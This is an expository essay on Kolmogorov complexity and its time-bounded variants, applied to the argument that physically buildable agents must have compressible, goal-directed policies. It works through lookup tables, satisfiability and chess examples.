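# Short programs, slow programs: compressibility and running time in agent policies

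## From physical limits to compressible policies

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is a system that receives observations from its surroundings and responds with actions. Its policy is the whole rule by which it responds. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines a policy as a mapping from the current history (the sequence of actions and observations so far) to a probability distribution over the next action. Deterministic policies, which assign exactly one action to each history, are easier to count. A chess program has a policy in this sense, and so does a thermostat, whose history is a sequence of temperatures and switchings, though only the latest temperature affects what it does next.

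If histories have a maximum length, one can write any policy as a lookup table that lists an action for each history. A thermostat's table for a single day of readings would repeat the same rule an astronomical number of times, and two lines of code could replace it. Some other policies have no description much shorter than their table.

One argument about artificial agents, based on this difference, is that any agent that can be physically built must have a policy with a much shorter form than its table, and that policies with short forms tend to look as if they pursue goals. If that is right, physics pushes every buildable agent towards goal-seeking, so the tendency comes not only from designers' choices or oversights. The argument's weak point is running time, because a short program can take longer than the age of the universe to pick one action.

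### What Kolmogorov complexity measures

The usual measure of shortness is plain Kolmogorov complexity, K, which bears the name of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. Fix a universal machine U, in effect a programming language. Then

K_U(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x },

the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes U print x and stop. A string of a million zeros has a tiny K, because "print a million zeros" is a short program. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K close to a million.

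We can apply K to a policy by listing all the histories in a fixed order and writing down the action for each. With two possible actions, the result is a string of N bits, where N is the number of histories, and the K of the policy is the K of that string. K is almost the same whether the program prints the whole string or takes one history and returns one action. A program that returns one action can print the whole string if it is wrapped in a loop, and a program that prints the string can return one action by printing everything and keeping one entry. Each conversion adds a little code, plus the few bits that state the horizon. The running times can differ by a factor of roughly N, which K doesn't measure, and K^t, Kt and KT were designed to account for running time.

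K depends on the choice of machine, but only up to an additive constant. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a number c such that K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c for every string x. The constant is the length of an interpreter for V written in U's language. For a policy with 2^300 entries, an interpreter of a few million bits is negligible. The constant does matter if someone can choose the machine after seeing the policy, because they can choose one with the policy built in as a one-bit instruction. Calling a policy compressible is therefore meaningful only for a machine fixed in advance, and any ordinary programming language will do.

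No program computes K for every string. Finding a short program for a string proves an upper bound on K, but no general procedure can prove that no shorter program exists, because some of the shorter candidates will still be running and there is no general way to tell whether they will ever stop.

### The argument in three steps

The argument grew out of a dispute about coherence theorems. Many writers on AI risk had reasoned that a very intelligent system would make consistent choices, that consistent choices amount to maximising the expected value of some utility function (a numerical score over outcomes), and that such a maximiser pursues goals. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to the last step. For any policy, he noted, one can define a utility function that equals 1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise, and the policy maximises that function.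 Every behaviour therefore maximises some utility function, and since not all behaviour is goal-directed, maximising a utility function does not imply having a goal. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this reasoning but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

Leike and colleagues had already used the same type of construction for a different purpose. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as its user intends. If H is not empty, some reward function makes every optimal policy stay inside H. One such function rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. Leike and colleagues added that in practice a reward model might lack the capacity to represent such a function, which is already a concern about size.

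A co-author of that paper, very probably David Krueger, then commented on Shah's post. Krueger (2019), in *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, appeals to the same construction and, in the discussion below it, to the same work by Laurent Orseau on telling agents from mere devices. The commenter first corrected Shah's scoring. If the policy prescribes an action that ends the episode at some history, an agent could refuse, lose one unit now, and collect a unit at every later step, so the policy would not be optimal for the function tailored to it. Rewarding membership in H fixes this, because one deviation puts the history outside H permanently. Shah replied that he had been assuming episodes never end, in which case both versions work.

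The comment's main point was that policies that are effectively random over histories are probably impossible to implement, because they look like lookup tables larger than the physical universe. Whatever people build is therefore some distance from that extreme.

1. A complete table for a policy over long histories fits into no physical device, so no buildable agent is one.
2. A buildable agent must produce its actions from something far smaller than the table, so its policy is compressible.
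3. A compressible policy looks approximately goal-directed: an observer predicts it well by supposing that it pursues a goal which is itself short to describe.

The comment was more tentative than this. It referred to "some level" of goal-directed behaviour, and to how much harder it is to build agents that are incoherent in an intuitive sense. Later in the exchange, the commenter suggested that the inference from coherence to goals basically holds once one considers computational complexity. That term normally covers running time as well as size, but the remark about tables concerns only size.

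### How soon the table overflows

*Computational Capacity of the Universe* (Lloyd, 2002) estimates the physical limits on computation. By the Margolus–Levitin theorem, a system with average energy E above its ground state needs at least πħ/2E of time to move from one state to a fully distinguishable one, so its energy limits the number of logical operations it can perform per second. Lloyd applies this limit to all the matter within the cosmic horizon over about 10^10 years and finds that it could have performed at most about 10^120 operations since the big bang. He estimates storage by converting the matter's maximum entropy, which it would reach if all of it turned into radiation, into bits. This gives about 10^90 bits, using every degree of freedom of every particle. Both figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, and Lloyd drops factors of 2 and π in deriving them.

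Suppose an agent receives one binary observation per step. If its policy is deterministic, the observations determine its actions, so after 300 steps there are 2^300 possible histories, or about 2 × 10^90. At one bit of action per entry, the table's entries for that single step need about twice Lloyd's 10^90 bits. Those 300 bits of observations are equivalent to about 38 characters of plain text, or one black-and-white picture of 20 by 15 pixels.

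The exact threshold depends on the assumptions. If gravitational degrees of freedom can also store information, Lloyd's figure rises to 10^120 bits and the table overflows at about 400 observations. But a full policy also has entries for histories containing actions the agent would never have taken. If actions are binary too, there are 4^n histories of n steps, and 150 steps are enough to exceed Lloyd's lower figure. The point also holds for ordinary storage, since a complete table outgrows a gigabyte at the 33rd binary observation.

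Suppose an agent enters deployment with S bits, counting its program, weights, tables and hardware layout, and computes its actions from them. Those bits, together with a simulator of fixed length c for the physical laws governing the hardware, describe the agent's policy, so K(policy) ≤ S + c. For any agent with a few hundred bits of experience, S is far below N, so the policy is compressible. The inequality holds however well or badly the agent performs.

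A counting proof shows how small a share of all policies this leaves. There are 2^N binary policies over N histories. The number of programs shorter than N − c bits is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(N−c−1) = 2^(N−c) − 1,

and each program prints at most one policy. So fewer than one policy in 2^c has a description more than c bits shorter than its table. With c = 10 that is fewer than one in 1,024. For an agent with 310 binary observations N is about 2 × 10^93, and even if the agent could use all 10^90 bits in Lloyd's universe, its policy would have to come from a fraction of the whole smaller than one in 2 to the power of 2 × 10^93. The "effectively random" policies of the comment are nearly all the policies there are.

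So far the reasoning is solid, and none of it concerns goals. The tiny compressible minority contains the thermostat, the policy that always does the same thing, and the policy that acts on whether it has seen an even or an odd number of ones. It also contains a short trivial utility function for each of its members. Shah's function, which pays the agent for obeying its policy, needs only the program for the policy and a comparison, so whenever the policy is short the function is short as well. Anyone who defends the third step has to show that some goal predicts the behaviour without being the policy over again. (Shah's own answer in the thread was a robot that twitches at random, which is perfectly easy to build.)

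Probably the best reason to expect goals anyway is Krueger's argument that, for a complex enough task, the simplest solution may be to set up a more agent-like process and let it solve the task. Selection for short policies that also perform well might then favour goal-seekers. This argument depends on performance, which the storage argument leaves out. But Krueger also notes that designers can make an agent short-sighted or hard-code a flawed model of the world into it, and doubts the strong thesis that enough capacity and optimisation pressure make any learner pursue consequences.

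### The table as a thought experiment

Philosophers had discussed the giant table decades earlier. John McCarthy mentioned it in passing in 1956, and in 1981 Block based a full argument on it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Block's machine stores every typed conversation that could take place within an hour and in which one of the two parties comes across as a sensible person. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that opens with everything typed so far and prints the next remark in it. For an hour it would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. Block denies that the machine is intelligent, since all it does is search a list. He uses it to defend psychologism, his name for the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems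 could match in all their actual and potential behaviour and one of them could still lack intelligence. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but finds the evidence for this in its linguistic behaviour, not in its inner process.

The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson looks instead at how the machine grows with the length of the conversation. Doubling the length roughly squares the number of possible conversations, but a human being can handle the longer conversation without any such growth. One can therefore agree with Block that the table has no intelligence and still treat good conversation as evidence of intelligence, provided that the system's resources grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the conversation's length. Physical limits do not refute Block, because he needs only a machine that is possible in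 principle. But they do change what his example can teach about machines that people might meet, since a device the size of a filing cabinet that talks sensibly for an hour cannot contain his list.

Aaronson's condition covers running time as well as size. The attempts to turn the point into mathematics have mostly kept the size.

### Three attempts to exclude tables

Alex Altair and colleagues, in work from 2024, asked whether a system that behaves like an agent must also have the structure of one, by which they meant roughly a model of the world, a process of planning and a representation of values. A giant table is the obvious counterexample: for any policy that performs well there is a table with the same behaviour and no such structure. Their remedy is a filter. Run every policy in every environment of some class for t steps, score the results, and keep the set

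{ π : performance(π, t) ≥ r and length(π) ≤ n }.

A table needs a row for every sequence of observations, so its length grows exponentially with t while n stays fixed. When t is large, any policy that fits within n must therefore encode its responses more compactly than by listing them. But n must be large enough to allow at least one real agent, since a ten-line program performs well at very little. Altair and colleagues hope for a theorem that takes the length of a policy, the duration of the test and the shortfall from ideal performance, and gives a minimum degree of agent-like structure. The theorem can't yet be stated precisely, because "degree of structure" has no definition.

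Alfred Harwood's *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) answers a smaller question: if a black box takes in strings and returns strings, and we know the length of the program inside, when can we be sure that the program is not a lookup table? Harwood defines a lookup table as any program that stores a representation of each input and its output and searches through them. The entries can be compressed, as long as one can still point to a row and name the input and output it represents.

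Let the table hold n pairs, hence 2n cells. Suppose the i-th distinct string occurs m_i times and has a codeword of l_i bits, so that the cells take L = Σ m_i l_i bits in all. To do without separators the codewords must be uniquely decodable, which by the Kraft–McMillan inequality requires Σ 2^(−l_i) ≤ 1. Minimising L under this constraint gives l_i = log₂(2n/m_i), and so

L_min = Σ m_i log₂(2n/m_i) = 2n · H,

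where H is the entropy of the distribution of strings over cells. Frequent strings get short codewords, just as in the standard codes for data compression. If all the strings differ, L_min is 2n log₂(2n). A program shorter than L_min that has answered all n inputs correctly is not a table.

Harwood begins with a box tested on a hundred inputs, where each input and output is a billion bits long. Written out plainly, the table of inputs and outputs takes 200 billion bits. If all 200 strings differ, the bound is only 200 × log₂ 200, or about 1,529 bits. The decoder would account for most of the difference, because it has to turn short codewords back into billion-bit strings. The bound leaves out the decoder's length, so it is safe but very loose.

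It can still be useful, as in Harwood's main example, where the box seems to append a thousand zeros to whatever it receives. If no test input itself ends in a thousand zeros, every cell of the table would be different. For a program of 1,000 bits, 71 correct answers are enough to exclude a table, because the table would have 142 cells, and 142 × log₂ 142 is about 1,015. A program that really appends zeros stays the same length however many inputs anyone tries.

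The result depends on how a table is defined. If a table lists its actions in a fixed order of histories, it doesn't need to store the histories, so n binary actions take only n bits, which is below Harwood's minimum. The complete policy table has this layout, so the plain count N is the safer figure for whole policies. Commenters also raised mixed cases, such as a program that reduces its input modulo some number and then looks up the remainder. Harwood accepts that this program does some degree of actual computing, which seems right, but it makes "not a table" a very broad category.

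*Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, a product of the Dovetail Research Fellowship, replaces the size limit with a test of robustness. It considers a growing sequence of finite environments, each containing the previous one and each with a finite set of goals. A policy's performance in the n-th environment is the sum of its success probabilities over all pairs of starting state and goal, and its robustness is the rate at which this sum grows with n. A policy that succeeds in any single environment need not be structured, because a finite table can come arbitrarily close to optimal performance there.

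A lookup-table policy now means a finite list of inputs, each with its action, plus one default action for everything else. Every input includes the starting state and the goal, so a finite list can mention only finitely many such pairs, say C of them. On these the policy scores at most C in total, however large the environment becomes. On all other pairs it never meets a listed input, and does exactly what a constant policy with the same default action would do. Hence

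performance_n(table) ≤ C + performance_n(constant policy),

and no table is more robust than the constant policy it falls back on.

A policy that is more robust than every constant policy cannot be a table, meaning a finite list of inputs and their actions with one default action for all other inputs. At least two of its actions must therefore each result from infinitely many inputs. The theorem assumes that policies run on finite automata, which have a fixed number of internal states, read the input one symbol at a time, and output the action assigned to the state they stop in. Such a machine can map infinitely many strings to one action only by going through a cycle of states, so it must contain at least two "classifying" cycles, one for each of two actions.

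The result does infer structure from behaviour, but not much structure. The two cycles may even run through the same states. A two-state machine that switches state at every symbol, giving one action after inputs of even length and another after inputs of odd length, has the required form but pursues no goal. The post presents the result as a starting point that is far from a definition of an agent, and describes the loops as a sign that robust policies exploit patterns shared between inputs.

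### A short program that tries every answer

A commenter on Harwood's post described a program that is hard to classify and asked whether it is more like a function or a table. Given x, the program tries every possible y until one passes a test P(x, y), which is true only when y = f(x). Harwood answered that to test whether y = f(x), the program must already have calculated f(x) and stored it somewhere. The commenter explained that the program can check an answer but can find one only by trying them all, like a person who has an equation but no idea how to solve it.

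The commenter has the stronger argument. Leike and colleagues, for another purpose, give the standard example of finding a round trip in a graph that visits every vertex exactly once. A proposed trip is quick to check, but finding one can take exponential time with known algorithms. The crudest method tries the possible orders one by one. Written as a policy (the observation is a graph, the action is a trip), that method takes a few lines of code, which work for graphs of every size. But a graph with 82 vertices has 81! orders to try from a given starting point, about 5.8 × 10^120, which exceeds Lloyd's limit on the number of operations the universe could have performed in its history. *The Whole Universe Can't Search 500 Bits* (Omohundro, 2014) makes the same comparison with a higher figure from Lloyd's work, 10^122 operations. That is about 2^405, so even a computer made of everything in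 the visible universe could not search all combinations of 500 bits.

By plain K, the brute-force policy is about as compressed as a policy can be. It contains no table, and Harwood's bound correctly does not classify it as one. It easily meets the length limit in Altair's filter, and it would also pass the performance test if the environment waited for its answers, because t counts exchanges with the environment and not the computing steps between them. The Dovetail theorem does not apply to it, because the theorem covers finite automata, which make one move per input symbol and cannot compute for longer. The extension to Turing machines, which can run for any length of time, is still future work. The program also fits easily within the limit of 10^90 bits that rules out the table. The limit of 10^120 operations does rule it out, but none of the three steps includes that limit.

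## Measures of description length that charge for running time

The brute-force route finder counts as compressed because plain K measures the length of its code and nothing else. The same goes for the best possible policy for any task that is simple to describe. Take an environment E with computable rules, a goal G in the form of a computable score for whole histories, and a horizon (the number of steps over which the score runs), which can count as part of the goal. A short program can then read the history so far, go through every possible continuation up to the horizon, work out which next action gives the best expected score, and output that action. It consists of c bits of fixed code plus descriptions of E and G, so the optimal policy π* satisfies

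K(π*) ≤ K(E) + K(G) + c,

give or take a few bits to mark where one description ends and the next begins.

Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, proves a similar bound while looking for a measure of how difficult an environment is. The environments are deterministic, and their descriptions include the rewards and the policies of any other agents. The simplest of the best policies then has a K no larger than the K of the environment plus the K of the number of steps, up to a constant. The reverse does not hold, because a very complex environment can have a simple best policy. One line of code is enough, for example, if the environment emits an incompressible stream of observations and rewards the agent for copying each one.

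Hernández-Orallo remarks that a parallel bound for sequences of actions would fail for a measure that takes time into account. In chess, for example, somebody who knows the rules and the opponent's moves could find the quickest win given unlimited time, but has no easy way to work it out. The bound can fail by a large margin. With binary actions and binary observations, each further step multiplies the number of continuations by four, so a horizon of 300 steps gives 4^300, or 2^600, continuations. The horizon adds about nine bits to K, because 300 has nine binary digits, but in a measure that adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time, searching all the continuations contributes 600 bits.

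Because K ignores running time, the policies with small K include the perfect pursuit of every simply stated goal in every simply stated environment, whether or not any machine could carry it out. These are as goal-directed as a policy can be, so counting them in the argument from compressibility to goals can make compressible policies look more goal-directed than the buildable ones are.

### K^t, Kt and KT

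K^t puts a hard limit on running time. Lu and Oliveira (2022), in *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity*, write it as

K^t(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x within t steps },

where |p| is the length of the program p in bits. Somebody has to fix t beforehand, often as a function of the length of x, and a program that needs t + 1 steps does not count at all.

Leonid Levin's measure, Kt, has no limit and adds a charge for time instead:

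Kt(x) = min { |p| + log₂ t : U(p) = x within t steps }.

Doubling the running time increases Kt by as much as adding one bit to the program. Lu and Oliveira illustrate this with prime numbers. The fastest deterministic method they report for producing an n-bit prime takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, and a program for it needs only about log n bits to specify n. For n = 1,000, the K of the resulting prime is therefore tiny, but this method gives only an upper bound of a little over 500 on its Kt.

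KT adds the running time itself rather than its logarithm. Allender, Buhrman and colleagues (2005), in *Power from Random Strings*, define it in terms of single bits:

KT(x) = min { |d| + t : from d and i, U determines the i-th bit of x within t steps, for every i }.

One step of running time now counts as much as one bit of description. The description d contains the code and any stored data, and the machine can read d at any address, so it can use one entry of a long table without reading the rest. The machine has to output only one bit of x, so t can be far smaller than the length of x.

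Unlike K, these three measures are computable, because each limits how long a candidate program must be run. K^t can be found by running every program up to about the length of x for t steps. For Kt and KT, a program that simply contains x gives a value only slightly above the length of x, so any other candidate can be dropped once its running time pushes its own value above that.

K^t and Kt are computable, but not necessarily quickly. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) discusses how hard they are to compute. Deciding whether K^t lies below some threshold is in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check, and it has no fast algorithm if one-way functions (easy to compute, hard to invert) exist. Kt can be computed in exponential time, and nobody has proved that it can't be computed in polynomial time. These times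 are relative to the length of x. A policy with 2^300 entries is too long even to read, so in practice people establish upper bounds on K^t and Kt by exhibiting a program.

### Charging for one action at a time

Once running time counts, treating a policy as one long string gives misleading results, because an agent never prints its whole table of actions. It only has to find one action for its current history. Printing N entries takes at least N steps. With 300 binary observations the table has 2^300 entries, so even the policy "always do nothing" has a Kt above 300, nearly all of it from the printing time. If t is below 2^300, no program can print a policy of this size within the limit, so K^t is undefined.

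The total also doesn't measure how long an agent using the program takes to act. Suppose one program prints one entry per step, and another does the same after N steps of preliminary calculation on which every entry depends. Printing the whole table takes the first program N steps and the second 2N, so their values differ by one bit. But an agent using the first program can act immediately, while one using the second must wait N = 2^300 steps, unless somebody has already done the calculation and stored the result.

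Wyeth and Sturtivant (2023), in *A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory*, make a similar point about strings in general: generating all of x is wasteful if the task is to return a bit of x from its position. Allender and colleagues put K^t and Kt into the single-bit form as well. Applied to a policy π with histories h, the definitions become

K^t(π) = min { |p| : U(p, h) = π(h) within t steps, for every h },

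Kt(π) = min { |p| + log₂ t : U(p, h) = π(h) within t steps, for every h },

KT(π) = min { |p| + t : U(p, h) = π(h) within t steps, for every h }.

Allender and colleagues note that the change alters Kt by at most a logarithmic term. That is negligible for most strings, but the logarithm of a policy's table length is the number of bits in a history. In the example it is 300, which is all that printing the table added to Kt. The single-action form is therefore the right one for agents.

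All three definitions take the slowest history as the standard. In *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, Hernández-Orallo (2018) points out that an agent may do very few operations at idle moments and exponentially many at others, or may even fail to halt, and that the maximum, minimum and average all have drawbacks as summaries. The maximum is strict, since it gives an enormous KT to a policy that takes a millisecond on nearly every history and a year on one in a billion. An engineer would add a time-out and probably never notice the difference, but this would technically change the policy.

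### Circuit size

A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of logic gates. Each gate takes one or two bits and returns one, and the circuit size of a function is the number of gates in the smallest circuit that computes it on inputs of a fixed length. For a policy with two possible actions, the inputs are the m bits of the history and the output is the action. Goldberg and colleagues describe a small circuit as "a compressed representation with a local decoder", meaning that one can recover any entry of the table without unpacking the rest. Evaluating a circuit always halts, and Wyeth and Sturtivant note that the time it takes is proportional to the number of gates.

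KT and circuit size stay fairly close. A circuit with s gates can be described by a list of its gates, with about 2 log₂ s bits per gate to identify its two inputs, plus a general program that evaluates the list. A program can be turned into a circuit with one layer of gates for each step of the computation, where each layer computes the machine's state from the previous state. Allender and colleagues prove that, ignoring constants and logarithms, KT is at most about s², and s is at most about KT⁴ or KT² times m, whichever is larger. So if either grows at most polynomially in m, the length of a history (rather than in the table length 2^m), the other does too. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (Monroe, 2026) also restates the result in terms of m.

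The bounds are loose enough that a policy with a KT of one million could need 10^24 gates, and Wyeth and Sturtivant suspect that the two measures do not capture quite the same idea. Still, the layered construction shows why a short, slow program need not lead to a small circuit, since a program that runs for 2^400 steps becomes a circuit with 2^400 layers. Allender and colleagues know of no comparable relationship between K^t and circuit size.

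They do find a relation that connects KT with both K and Kt. If the machine has an extra instruction that immediately solves any exponential-time problem, KT measured on that machine equals Kt, up to a constant factor. If the instruction instead determines whether a given program ever halts, KT equals K, up to a constant factor and a term of about m bits. So K is roughly the circuit size a policy would have if circuits could include a gate that solves the halting problem, and Kt is roughly its circuit size if they could include gates for every exponential-time problem.

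Charles Bennett's logical depth, from 1988, keeps length and time apart instead of adding them. In one common form it is

depth_s(x) = min { time(p) : U(p) = x and |p| ≤ K(x) + s },

the shortest running time among programs at most s bits longer than the shortest one. A million zeros are shallow, and so are a million coin tosses, because the best program for the tosses more or less just contains them. An object is deep if it has a short description but every description of nearly that length takes a long time to unfold. The allowance s matters a great deal, since with a large enough s the program can contain the object in full.

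Bennett also proved a "slow growth law", by which a fast process is very unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one. Applied loosely to agents, the law implies that a deep policy requires a long computation at some point. Either the agent does this computation whenever it acts, or its stored information already contains the results.

### Satisfiability with 40 and with 400 variables

A Boolean formula combines true-or-false variables using "and", "or" and "not". It is satisfiable if some assignment of values makes the formula true. Suppose the observation is a formula with n variables, written in 2^16 bits (with padding if necessary), and the correct action is "yes" if it is satisfiable and "no" otherwise. A brute-force program tries all 2^n assignments. Suppose its code takes 2,000 bits and checking one assignment takes one step per bit of the formula. In the worst case, the program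 needs 2^(n+16) steps.

| Brute-force program | n = 40 | n = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Assignments to try | 1.1 × 10^12 | 2.6 × 10^120 |
| Steps per action | 7.2 × 10^16 | 1.7 × 10^125 |
| Length (upper bound on K) | about 2,000 | about 2,000 |
| Length + log₂ of steps (upper bound on Kt) | about 2,056 | about 2,416 |
| Length + steps (upper bound on KT) | 7.2 × 10^16 | 1.7 × 10^125 |
| Allowed for K^t with t = 10^17 | yes | no |

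With 40 variables, hardware that performs 10^13 steps per second finishes in about two hours. With 400 variables, checking every assignment would exceed Lloyd's limit of 10^120 operations for the whole universe, even at one operation per assignment. The bound on K hardly changes, because 40 takes six binary digits and 400 takes nine. Kt rises by 360 bits, an increase of less than a fifth. The bound on KT grows by a factor of about 10^108, and the hard limit excludes the larger case.

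This policy's table has 2^65,536 entries. If Kt were defined for printing the whole table, it would be at least 65,536 for either n, and the 360-bit difference between a computation that takes two hours and one that would effectively never finish would be small by comparison.

These figures are for one program, while each measure takes the minimum over all programs. This matters little for K, because 2,000 bits is already small. But KT and K^t could be much lower than the figures given here, since a faster program might exist, perhaps one with a lot of stored data. Depth could also be lower than the bound this program gives, which is 2^(n+16) if the program is within s bits of the shortest. Working solvers quickly settle many formulas with thousands of variables, but no known solver does so for every formula, and the policy has to be right on all of them.

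In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the worst-case time for 3SAT, where each condition involves at most three variables, must grow exponentially with n. Aaronson (2026) gives the new running time as roughly exp(n/√log n). If every hidden constant were 1, this would be about 10^71 steps at n = 400, which is within Lloyd's limit but far beyond any machine. The real constants could make the method slower than brute force at this size. Anthropic published a separate refutation within hours, and its paper states that the result does not address solving formulas in practice, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026).

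It is still unknown whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions also has a polynomial-time algorithm. *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (Root.cz, 2026) explains that this question, P versus NP, is not settled by the November 2026 proofs of VP ≠ VNP, its counterpart for algebraic computations. So nobody has ruled out small circuits for satisfiability, or a small KT. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would be about growth as n increases and would not decide the case n = 400.

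### Why Kt does not mark the border of feasibility

Lloyd's limit of 10^120 operations is easy to convert into the units of Kt:

log₂(10^120) = 120 × log₂ 10 ≈ 398.6.

So for any computation that the universe could have completed in its history, running time adds at most about 399 bits to the description length. For a program that needs 2^420 steps, more than two million times Lloyd's limit, it adds only 420 bits. The hardware in the satisfiability example can run about 2^60 steps in a day, which adds about 60 bits. The difference between a day on that hardware and everything the universe could have computed is therefore about 339 bits, or 42 characters of text.

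The lengths of programs differ by much more than that. Consider an agent with ten million bits of code and weights, which is small by current standards, that takes 2^30 steps per action. Its Kt is at most 10,000,030. The brute-force satisfiability program for 4,000 variables has a score of 2,000 + 4,016 = 6,016. By Kt, this program looks more than 1,600 times simpler than the agent, even though the agent runs on a phone and nobody could ever run the brute-force program. Any threshold high enough to admit the agent based on its own program also admits 2,000-bit programs that run for 2^9,998,000 steps, so no value of Kt separates the feasible programs from the others.

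Kt serves a different purpose, so this is not a flaw in it. 2^Kt is roughly the time needed to find an object by trying programs, which is why Levin's search algorithm uses it.

KT does better because a large t dominates the sum. But it counts one step the same as one bit, which is arbitrary. A device with 10^12 stored bits that takes a million steps per action gets about the same value as one with a million stored bits that takes 10^12 steps, though the two would suit quite different jobs. Separate limits on S and t seem better for describing what somebody can build, and K^t with a fixed t allows this.

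### From a device to a short and fast program

The bound K(π) ≤ S + c for an agent with S stored bits leaves out how long the agent takes. Suppose the agent never needs more than t steps per action. A well-designed universal machine can imitate any other machine with only a modest slowdown, from t steps to a constant times t log t, as both Allender and colleagues and Lu and Oliveira set out. Therefore

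K^t′(π) ≤ S + c, with t′ = c · t · log₂ t,

where c depends on the hardware's design but not on the history. *Minimum Circuit Size, Graph Isomorphism, and Related Problems* (2017) states the corresponding bound for KT, which in the same symbols is

KT(π) ≤ S + c · t · log₂ t.

If an agent stores a gigabyte of information and takes 10^12 steps per action, its policy has a description of about eight billion bits, which a universal machine can run in about 4 × 10^13 steps per action, times the constant.

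So realisability implies not just compressibility, but compressibility within a time limit. This strengthens the second step of the argument about goals without any new assumption. It also makes the third step easier to defend, because that step now has to hold only for policies that have a program both short and fast. Perfect optimisers that no device could run are no longer evidence for or against the claim.

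The reverse implication fails. Satisfiability only makes this plausible, because someone might yet find a fast program for it. A diagonal construction, like those used to show that more time allows more computation, proves it. There are 2^310 histories of 310 binary observations, so a table has N = 2^310, or about 2 × 10^93, entries. We run every program of up to 10^91 bits on every history for up to 10^130 steps and list the complete tables that result. There are fewer than 2^(10^91 + 1) such programs but 2^N possible tables, so most tables are missing from the list. We choose the missing table that comes first in alphabetical order.

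The policy with that table has a very small K. The preceding paragraph is nearly a program for it, and a few thousand bits should be enough. But by construction, no program of up to 10^91 bits produces its actions within 10^130 steps each. If a device within Lloyd's limits of 10^90 bits and 10^120 operations had this policy, the bound on K^t would imply that such a program exists. The gaps between these figures are large enough to cover the simulator and the slowdown, unless the constants are absurdly large. So nothing in the universe could carry out this policy, even though it is highly compressible by plain K.

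### Noise and the choice of machine

The derivation from a device assumes that the same history always leads to the same action. Real hardware is noisy, and some agents randomise on purpose, so the record of a single run can contain random bits that no program can compress. Lu and Oliveira describe a randomised version of K^t, written rK^t, that applies when the device takes one particular action with probability at least 2/3 at every history. It is the length of the shortest program that, with access to random bits, produces the right output within t steps with probability at least 2/3. The program is still a fixed string, and the bound of S + c bits carries over.

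One can also remove the coin tosses, using an argument that goes back to Leonard Adleman. Suppose there are two actions and histories of m bits, and the device's program is run 13m times on the same history. By a standard bound, the majority answer is wrong with probability at most e^(−13m/18), which is less than 2^(−m). The expected number of wrong answers over all 2^m histories is then below one, so at least one fixed sequence of coin tosses gives the right answer for every history. Storing that sequence makes the program deterministic. With m = 300 and 1,000 random bits per run, this takes 3,900 runs and 3.9 million stored bits, which is tolerable. Goldberg and colleagues add that, under common assumptions about replacing randomness, the extra length shrinks to a logarithmic term if the time limit may grow polynomially.

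If an agent has no favoured action, like a robot that twitches at random, no table can list one for each history. We must instead describe the probability of each action at each history, and a short program that draws actions with those probabilities does this well enough.

The choice of universal machine also matters more once time counts. Allender and colleagues report that changing the machine changes K by at most a constant and Kt by at most a logarithmic term, while KT can change by a constant factor times a logarithm. K^t is the most sensitive. Its value at a fixed t can change enormously, because a program that just meets the limit on one machine may just miss it on another. Raising the limit from t to c · t · log t removes this problem. A statement such as "compressible within 10^17 steps" therefore has no exact meaning unless the machine is named. But a gap like the one between 40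 and 400 variables, a factor of 2^360 for the brute-force program, is far too large for any reasonable choice of machine to close.

A chip that performs ten thousand operations at once can respond quickly even when t, counted in operations, is large. Similarly, a circuit's delay depends on its depth, the longest path from an input to the output, while its size counts every gate. Lloyd's 10^120 is also a total number of operations, including those performed in parallel, so t must be counted in operations rather than seconds to be compared with it.

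## Chess played by search, by table and by trained network

Chess allows a direct comparison between short, slow policies and long, fast ones, because people have specified or built players at both extremes and at several points in between. All of them have the same goal, which takes one sentence to state. Chess also has a common measure of strength, the Elo rating. The difference between two ratings predicts the result, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. But ratings depend on the pool of opponents, so the same player's ratings in two pools can differ by hundreds of points.

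### Exhaustive minimax

Minimax works backwards from the end of the game. A final position counts as +1 if the player has won, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Each earlier position takes the highest value among its successors if the player is to move, and the lowest if the opponent is. The player then makes a move that leads to the highest value. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described this method and estimated its cost. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 10^3 possibilities, and 40 moves by each side give 10^120 variations. At one variation per microsecond, the first move would take about 3 × 10^106 years. (Shannon wrote "over 10^90 years", which is true but a large understatement.)

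By coincidence, 10^120 is also Lloyd's limit for the whole universe. The program needs very little memory because it can try the variations one at a time and store only the current one. Its code consists of the rules of chess and a search loop.

For some games a short program can also be fast. Shannon's example is Nim, in which players take matches from piles. If you write the size of each pile in binary, one under the other, the player to move loses against correct play exactly when every column has an even number of ones. Minimax would find equally good moves, but only by trying every continuation. In 1914 Torres y Quevedo built a machine that played one small part of chess by explicit rules, forcing mate with king and rook against king. Shannon doubted that there is a simple and exact formula for all of chess, but nobody has proved that there isn't.

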